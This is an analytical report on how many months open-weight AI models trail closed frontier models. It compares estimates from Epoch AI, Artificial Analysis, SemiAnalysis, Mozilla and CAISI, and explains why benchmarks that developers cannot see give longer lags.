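# The capability lag between open-weight and closed frontier AI models, and whether it will last

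## What open-weight models are, and what it means for them to lag

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets people use it only through a service, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. The best-known open-weight families are Meta's Llama and, from Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Since 2023 the strongest model available has nearly always been closed, and an open-weight model has reached about the same level some months later. That delay is the capability lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, put the average at three months in October 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of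 six to ten months in hacking skills over most of 2025. The two figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of lag.

### Weights, code, data and licences

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types in. The architecture determines which numbers are multiplied together, and training sets the values of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that the weights determine how much each part of the input counts, and so how the model behaves. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Someone who downloads the trained weights doesn't have to repeat that computation. With enough hardware, they can run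 the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires developers to make freely available the weights, the code used to build the dataset and train the system, and all the training data they may legally share, on legal terms that the Initiative approves. Many developers who advertise an "open" model publish the weights and little else. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, listed OLMo and Pythia among the models that meet the definition and Llama and Mixtral among those that do not. An outsider can in principle rebuild OLMo from scratch and study what went into it, but can only run and modify Llama. This difference hardly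 matters for the lag, since the weights are enough to use a model's capabilities.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences, which Epoch AI's tables class as unrestricted (such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6), restricted-use (Llama 3.1-405B) or non-commercial (Mistral Large 2). The restrictions may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it, and conclude that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits.

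A company can release some models with open weights and keep others closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Google DeepMind keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards when someone gets around them, refuse or ban particular customers, and withdraw the model altogether. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control because, as AISI explains, anyone can then copy and redistribute the files and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Users control the software around the model, so they can run it without the developer's request filters, and they can often undo the refusals trained into the model itself. The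 loss of control also benefits honest users, because the developer can no longer change or discontinue a model they depend on.

### The frontier, the lag and the score gap

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Developers and researchers judge capability mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts. The score gap is the difference in points, on one day, between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The lag is a length of time, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction:

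lag = D − T

D is the release date of an open-weight model with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher.

Data from 17 June 2026 on that page show how different the two measures can look. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several current benchmarks. It matched OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 after a lag of 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a gap of nine points.

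The speed of progress connects the lag in months to the gap in scores. If the frontier climbs r points a month, an open-weight model that trails by L months trails by about r × L points. The score gap can widen while the lag shrinks if r grows by a larger factor than L falls. Suppose the closed frontier starts at 100 and gains one point a month for a year, with open-weight models six months behind. In the second year, closed models gain three points a month and open developers cut their lag to four months. The score gap grows from 6 points at the end of the first year to 12 at the end of the second.

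| | Closed frontier | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| End of year 2 | 148 | 136 | 12 points | 4 months |

The open-weight models are a third closer than before in months but twice as far behind in points. The opposite happens when progress slows. At half a point a month, a lag of eight months is a gap of only four points. A reader who hears that "the gap is closing" has to find out whether the speaker means months or points.

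Measuring the lag in months makes it easier to compare across tests, because a point on one index is not equivalent to a point on another. On a test capped at 100 per cent, the score gap also shrinks towards zero as both models approach the top, even if one can do more that the test doesn't measure.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The 3.4 months reported for GLM-5.2 was its lag on a single day in June. If no stronger open-weight model had come out by mid-August, the lag would have grown to about 5.4 months, even though the model and its score were the same. Measuring only on the days when open models are released therefore tends to give a shorter lag than averaging daily measurements, as Epoch AI did in its 2026 estimate.

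### Looking back and looking forward

Today's best open-weight model matches some past closed model, and the backward-looking question is how old that closed model is. Analysts can answer it now because both models exist and have scores. The forward-looking question is when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. In June 2026, nobody could measure how long Fable 5 would keep its lead, because no open-weight model had matched it yet.

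For any one pair of models, the forward-looking and backward-looking questions have the same answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. If R1 counts as the match, the answer to both the forward-looking question in September and the backward-looking question in January is about 4.3 months, though nobody knew that in September.

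Estimating the forward-looking lag only from recent closed models whose lead has already ended gives too short an answer. Suppose closed laboratories released three record-setting models in January, and open developers matched one of them in April. In June, the average over finished cases is three months, but the other two leads have already lasted five months and will end up longer. The estimate leaves out these longer leads because they haven't ended yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. Dating each lag by the open-weight release that ended it avoids this problem and allows a fair comparison between this year's figure and last year's.

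The backward-looking figure is a weak forecast when closed models have just made a large jump. AISI found that open-weight models had nearly kept up with closed models' fast gains in hacking skills up to February 2026, but cautioned that this was not a prediction that later open-weight models would match the larger jumps it saw in April from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People preparing for a capability to become downloadable need a forward-looking estimate, but have to make do with the backward-looking figure.

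### A worked example: o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

Even for a single closed model with a known release date, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. In January 2025, R1 reached scores on several individual benchmarks that o1-preview had been the first to reach. If that counts as catching up, the lag is 130 days, the 4.3 months given above.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures the lag to a later date. It uses benchmarks typical of the period, including the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard and obscure questions. It scores each model relative to the period's best result, set at 100, and combines the results into one composite. The January R1 began 12.1 points behind on this composite. The revised R1, which DeepSeek published on 28 May 2025, scored 78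 and closed the gap. It came out 258 days, or about 8.5 months, after o1-preview.

The lag changes again if the full version of o1 is the model to match. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its October 2025 table, the revised R1 scores 139.6, five points above o1-preview and less than one point below the full o1 at its high reasoning setting, which OpenAI made available on 17 December 2024. If a gap of less than one point counts as a match, the lag is about 5.3 months.

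Nobody disputes these dates. The longest count is twice the shortest because SemiAnalysis required parity on a composite, while the shortest is based on parity on only some of the tests such a composite might include. The shorter count may well be the relevant one for a user with one particular task. The 8.5-month count seems better supported as a measure of general ability, since a model that matches another on a few tests but trails it by 12 points on a broader set has not caught up overall.

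### Choices behind every estimate

Measuring the lag starts with choosing tests, which is difficult over several years because models from 2023 fail nearly everything on a hard modern benchmark, and models from 2026 get nearly everything right on an old one. RedMonk (2026), a software-industry analyst firm, used only benchmarks with several years of scores. This excluded newer and more demanding tests, and the firm warned that another selection might give different results. yaroslavvb applies one current index to every date and accepts that the ordering of the 2023 models at the bottom is noisy. Cloutier and colleagues switch to new benchmarks for each period, so their scores from different periods do not form one series.

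The measured lag also depends on the subject of the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes 2026 estimates of four months on Epoch's combined index and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on benchmarks whose tasks developers cannot see beforehand. Users don't always prefer the model with the higher score. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, may outscore Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

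Measuring the lag also requires a rule for dating models. Epoch AI's tables give two dates for OpenAI's o3, a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The 117 days between them are about as long as some estimates of the whole lag. Open-weight models raise the same problem, because a company may announce a model before anyone can download it. To test Kimi K3, AISI waited for the weights, which were due at the end of July 2026. Updated versions can also be misdated. Epoch AI's October 2025 table lists the revised R1 with its own release date in May but the original's publication date in January, and using the January date would credit DeepSeek with the revised model's score four months too early. The lag could also be counted from the end of training. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so that rule would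 add about seven months to any lag measured from it.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Benchmark scores are noisy, so in October 2025 Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, which had 126. A stricter rule lengthens the lag. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, the average would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model's best-guess score had to be higher than the closed model's.

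The last choice is whether to count withheld models, which a developer has trained but not released, or has released only to selected users. Most estimates leave them out because they lack scores. Epoch AI's 2026 table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its figure may therefore understate the true lag. Open models four months behind the best released model could be much further behind the best model that exists.

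## How many months behind: estimates from combined scores

Most estimates of the lag in general ability use a combined score, which puts models from different years on one scale even if they were never run on the same test. The best documented is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI has used it to estimate the general lag twice, at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

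### Building the index

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The test-takers here are AI models, and each benchmark plays the part of a question. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

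expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, a model at 160 about 73 per cent, and a model at 140 about 27 per cent. Epoch AI searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores together. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

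A model needs results on enough benchmarks, though not all of them, to get an ECI score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released with open weights on 24 April 2026, has no score in the data Epoch AI published with its May estimate. On another index, it had the shortest lag of any open-weight model that yaroslavvb examined.

The scores also change whenever Epoch AI adds results and refits the formula. OpenAI's o3 was almost six points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 data and less than three points below it in the May 2026 data, though neither model had changed. Score gaps from different editions are therefore hard to compare.

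### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson made the May 2026 estimate in four steps.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
2. They compared it with each model that had held the record on the index up to then.
3. They found the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
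4. They counted the days since that date, and averaged the counts over the whole period.

In the third step, Edwards and Emberson used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, to decide when a difference in scores was more than noise. They drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the full set, so that some results appeared more than once and others dropped out, and refitted the whole index. Repeating this many times gave every model a spread of possible scores. If the open-weight model beat a former record-holder in at least 5 per cent of these refitted versions, they counted it as having caught up.

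The average lag was four months, or six months under the stricter rule of comparing best-guess scores. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The 5 per cent rule is generous to open-weight models, because a model that loses 95 comparisons out of 100 still counts as level. The rule also produces a shorter lag when there are fewer benchmark results, because the spread of possible scores is wider and the weaker model can more easily win one comparison in twenty. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag that the data allow, and six months is the better central estimate.

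### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI score of 151.60 is slightly above those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.00) and GPT-5.1 (149.71). Leaving aside the slower and more expensive variants that OpenAI and Google also sell, the first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), released 153 days earlier on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it was released. By 28 May, the last day of Edwards and Emberson's analysis, the lag had grown to 6.3 months.

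Allowing for uncertainty in the scores shortens this lag. K2.6's score has an error range of 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's has a range of 150.8 to 161.4. These ranges mostly overlap, so it is unclear from the benchmarks which model is better. If K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is measured from the next record, set by GPT-5.2 (153.72), which was released on 11 December, and falls to 4.3 months. GPT-5.2 scores about a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 may well count as level with it too. The lag would then be measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28) on 5 February 2026, and would be 2.4 months on the day K2.6 came out.

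Overlapping ranges alone would be too loose a test, because K2.6's range overlaps even with that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later and which scored 6.6 points higher. Each of these ranges extends nearly 8 points above the model's score but only about 3 below it, which suggests that refitting the index tends to move all the recent models up or down together. Edwards and Emberson avoided most of this problem by comparing the two models within the same refitted version, where any shared movement cancels out.

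The stricter rule has its own weakness, because tiny score differences can move the result by months. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, just 0.06 points below GPT-5, so by best-guess scores it had not caught up with a model released eight months earlier. With 0.1 points more, it would have passed GPT-5, and the next flagship to beat would have been Gemini 3 Pro, which was only 4.6 months old.

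### Whether the lag grew between Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered January 2023 to October 2025 and had a headline figure of three months. The detailed calculation gave a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a score gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For each level of the index, Emberson measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached it, then averaged over the levels. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, reached GPT-4's level after about 14 months.

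Averaging over levels gives the most weight to periods in which scores rose quickly, while the 2026 method gives every day equal weight. This change alone could explain the difference between three months and four, and four months is well inside the earlier interval. The lag also varied greatly within the earlier period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

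Missing scores affected the October estimate as well. Epoch AI warned that the estimate probably overstated the most recent gap, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b didn't yet have enough results for a score, and it expected them to improve on DeepSeek's revised R1. In the May 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b is slightly below the revised R1, at 140.8 against 142.2. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released in July 2025, scored 145.8, so the October estimate did overstate the gap.

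The score gap provides another check on the May estimate because it doesn't depend on a rule about significance. On 28 May 2026, the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 7.75 points ahead of K2.6, very close to the average gap of 8. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag looks short by comparison.

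Part of the reason is that the closed frontier rises in jumps. K2.6 scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag for any open-weight model in that gap is counted only from the day Gemini 3 Pro was released.

### Estimates from the Artificial Analysis indexes

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, publishes the other combined score that analysts often use to estimate the lag. yaroslavvb looked at 324 open-weight models and kept the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model. Their lag at release ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Recent releases were mostly 2 to 3.5 months behind.

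The long lag for DeepSeek-V3 is doubtful. yaroslavvb's index puts it level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, but in Epoch AI's October 2025 data it scores more than five points higher. The first closed model to exceed it there is o1-preview, released in September 2024, which makes the lag about three and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues, using four benchmarks typical of the time, found that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old. yaroslavvb's index uses current benchmarks, which separate older models poorly, so the apparent fall in the lag from ten months to about three depends partly on unreliable scores.

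Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives the newest estimate. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from when a closed model that scored at least as high first became publicly available to when the open model's weights became public.

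Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, the earlier Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind and Llama 3.1-405B 71 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind, so the short lag depends on Chinese releases. In May 2026, *Prediction* (2026), a post on the vendor Doubleword's blog, extended a trend line on a single benchmark to a lag of zero on 3 December, the day Raschka counted 93 days.

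The Intelligence Index scores themselves give a more dramatic picture. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In September, after Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, K3 scored 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53. By late November, after further changes, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Together, these scores would suggest that the gap grew from 3 points to 18 in about four months. Some of that growth comes from new closed models and some from the new tests, and the published scores don't separate the two.

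### Mozilla's fit to METR's task lengths

METR, a research nonprofit, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trend lines to METR's data for its *State of Open Source AI* report. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's 15 September 2026 version put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, close to Epoch AI's four months. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models.

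Mozilla campaigns for open models. When it announced the first version of the report in July, it said open models were ["no longer playing catch-up"](Mozilla). Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

The trend lines are also a weak basis for forecasting. If they held, each doubling would cut the lag by 1.6 months, and open-weight models would catch up after about three more doublings, in under a year.

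METR's own measurements of open-weight models are sparse. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions evaluations of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. A commenter on the forum post *How far behind are open models?* wrote that the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was Kimi K2 in November 2025, and that it managed tasks of 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

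If the reader is right, Mozilla had no METR measurement of an open-weight model anywhere near the 8 to 12 hours it credits to closed ones. The direct comparison would also give a longer lag, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, more than eight months before the November version of Kimi K2. The post, which used METR's data along with 16 other benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

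### One reference model per period

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and the current period of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. For each period they choose a closed model that marked its start, and measure how long open developers took to match it on that period's benchmarks. They use new benchmarks for each period because, they argue, developers train towards a benchmark until it no longer separates good models from bad ones.

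The current period begins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. Its tests cover software engineering, web research and customer service in banking. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning period and about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first period, counting from that model's release to developers in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

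That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on the same tests, and open developers matched it six months later with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Opus 4.5 because most experts date the period from it and because it was more reliable in use. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a milestone, but they are a poor guide to which model was most capable. With GPT-5.2 as the reference, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The halving pattern is based on only three periods, so changing the milestone for one of them can undo it.

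The method also doesn't account for the models closed developers release in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the current period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### The estimates side by side

| Author | Published | Method | Period covered | Lag in months |
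|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson, Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, averaged over score levels | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 (3.5 before rounding) |
| Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days, 5 per cent rule | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same, by best-guess scores | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on release | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
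| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Trend lines through METR's task lengths | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on release | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 2.1 |
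| Raschka | December 2026 | The same, a month later | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |

The shortest figure in the table, 2.1 months, is the lag on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and by 3 December it was a month longer. The two six-month figures come from different tests and methods, but both require an open-weight model to score higher than a closed model that was at or near the frontier. Their agreement makes a six-month lag more credible for the first half of 2026. Raschka's figures suggest the lag may have been shorter by the end of the year, but they cover only one model on one index and don't account for error in the scores.

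Two other estimates from the autumn of 2026 are longer, but neither measures the general lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking skills. In November, Tom's Hardware guessed that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if American developers managed to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models.

All the figures in the table describe the strongest open-weight models, which few people can run on their own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware describes a Mozilla chart of models by hardware, on which the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for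 a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That longer delay applies to anyone who needs to keep the model on their own computer.

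## Why tests that developers cannot see give a longer lag

DeepSeek released the open-weight V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and by the summer analysts had given very different estimates of its lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb put it 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's average of four months for that spring falls in between. Two of CAISI's tests used tasks that are not public, which made it much harder for DeepSeek to prepare its model for them.

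### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. One of the two unpublished benchmarks is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. CAISI used its "semi-private" tasks, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the internet but a few outside companies may have seen. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. A model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

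Across the whole suite, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. When CAISI looked at the scores DeepSeek had published for V4 Pro, the model seemed about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag than its scores implied. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical report put V4 three to six months behind the best models and compared its reasoning and agent skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end of that range is only two months short of CAISI's figure.

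CAISI compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones, whereas the other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. The difference hardly matters here because V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, is open-weight.

### From solved tasks to a lag in months

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but in a simpler form with one number for each model and one for each task:

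p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is the same curve as in Epoch AI's formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). CAISI leaves out Epoch AI's number a and treats each task as a question, whereas Epoch AI treats each whole benchmark as one.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI reports θ on an Elo scale, like the one used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

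V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

If GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving each task, the gap between their benchmark averages can still be modest, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On a single task that V4 Pro solves 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time, but no benchmark in the suite has the two models at those scores. Suppose instead that V4 Pro solves one task 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 50. GPT-5.5 would then solve the easy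 task 99 per cent of the time and the hard one 61 per cent of the time, for an average of 80. The actual scores on ARC-AGI-2 are close to this, at 46 for V4 Pro and 79 for GPT-5.5.

CAISI calculates the lag in months by plotting each country's record-setting models by release date, fitting a straight line through each group and comparing the lines. Claude Opus 4.6, released eleven weeks before V4 Pro, scored 999. To be as close to the frontier as DeepSeek's published scores suggested, V4 Pro would have needed about 200 more points, or three times its odds of solving each task.

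### Where V4 Pro kept up and where it fell behind

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
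| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the first six benchmarks in the table, V4 Pro did slightly better on average than Opus 4.6. If CAISI had used only those six, it would have roughly confirmed the two-month lag. On each of the last three, V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5, so the eight-month figure depends on those three benchmarks.

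The mathematics results are weaker evidence than they look. All three models scored above 90 per cent on every test, so the tests could hardly have shown a large difference between them.

The hacking benchmark also gives reason to doubt that secrecy explains the lag. CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, consists of 285 difficult exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs, taken from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro still did badly, although CAISI ran it on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of its score from the fitted formula. Lack of access to the questions can't explain the poor result. DeepSeek may have put less effort into hacking skills.

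CAISI's earlier evaluations of Chinese models found a similar pattern. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, revised R1 and V3.1 with American models on public and private benchmarks. The differences were largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1. Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. It scored 93.1 per cent on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, above GPT-5's 91.8, and 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where GPT-5 had 89.8. But on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that is also public, it scored 40.0 against GPT-5's 73.5. Open-weight models were close to the frontier on questions with a short final answer and far behind on tasks that take many steps with software tools.

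DeepSeek's own results, as listed in Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop*, fit this pattern. V4 Pro led on the programming-contest test LiveCodeBench with 93.5 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.7, and had a higher rating than GPT-5.4 on Codeforces, another set of contest problems. DeepSeek also reported a large deficit on the factual test SimpleQA-Verified, where V4 Pro scored 57.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.6. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed because they chose different tests, and there is no sign that DeepSeek's figures were false. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 90 per cent where DeepSeek had reported 90.1.

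### Seventeen benchmarks compared by threshold

In the forum post discussed earlier, Ihle (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Ihle, who runs a private benchmark of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, compared nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, with eight private ones, including ARC-AGI-2, METR's task lengths and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

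The method divides each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. Suppose the best open-weight model so far has scored 22 per cent. One closed model scores 32 per cent in January, another scores 47 per cent in April, and a new open-weight model scores 41 per cent in August. The August model reaches the thresholds at 25 and 30 per cent seven months after the January model, and those at 35 and 40 per cent four months after the April model. Ihle counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, so the August release adds two data points, of seven months and four months. The lag at 45 per cent is still growing, because no open-weight model has reached that threshold.

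Ihle collected about 110 data points in this way and dated each one by the release of the open-weight model, which avoids the censoring problem. Many benchmarks lack scores for important models, so Ihle dropped a data point if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and Ihle overruled some of them, always to keep a data point.

The results are longer than a lag measured from the open-weight model's own score. In the example, the August model is four months behind, because a closed model passed 41 per cent in April, yet its two data points average five and a half months. Similarly, Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 in January 2026, although xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had beaten its score only about six months earlier. The effect is strongest when an open-weight model passes several thresholds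 at once, which happens more often on benchmarks that test few open-weight models. Private benchmarks are probably affected more, since outsiders can't run the missing models themselves. Ten months therefore probably overestimates how far the best open-weight model trails.

CAISI's result for V4 Pro can serve as a check, though Ihle left it out because CAISI had not run ARC-AGI-2 in the same way as the ARC Prize Foundation. If it had counted, V4 Pro's score of 46 per cent would have given a lag of about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 models, released in November 2025, and of eight or nine months at lower thresholds. The five-month lag is for the highest level V4 Pro reached on this semi-private test, where it was 33 points behind the best closed model.

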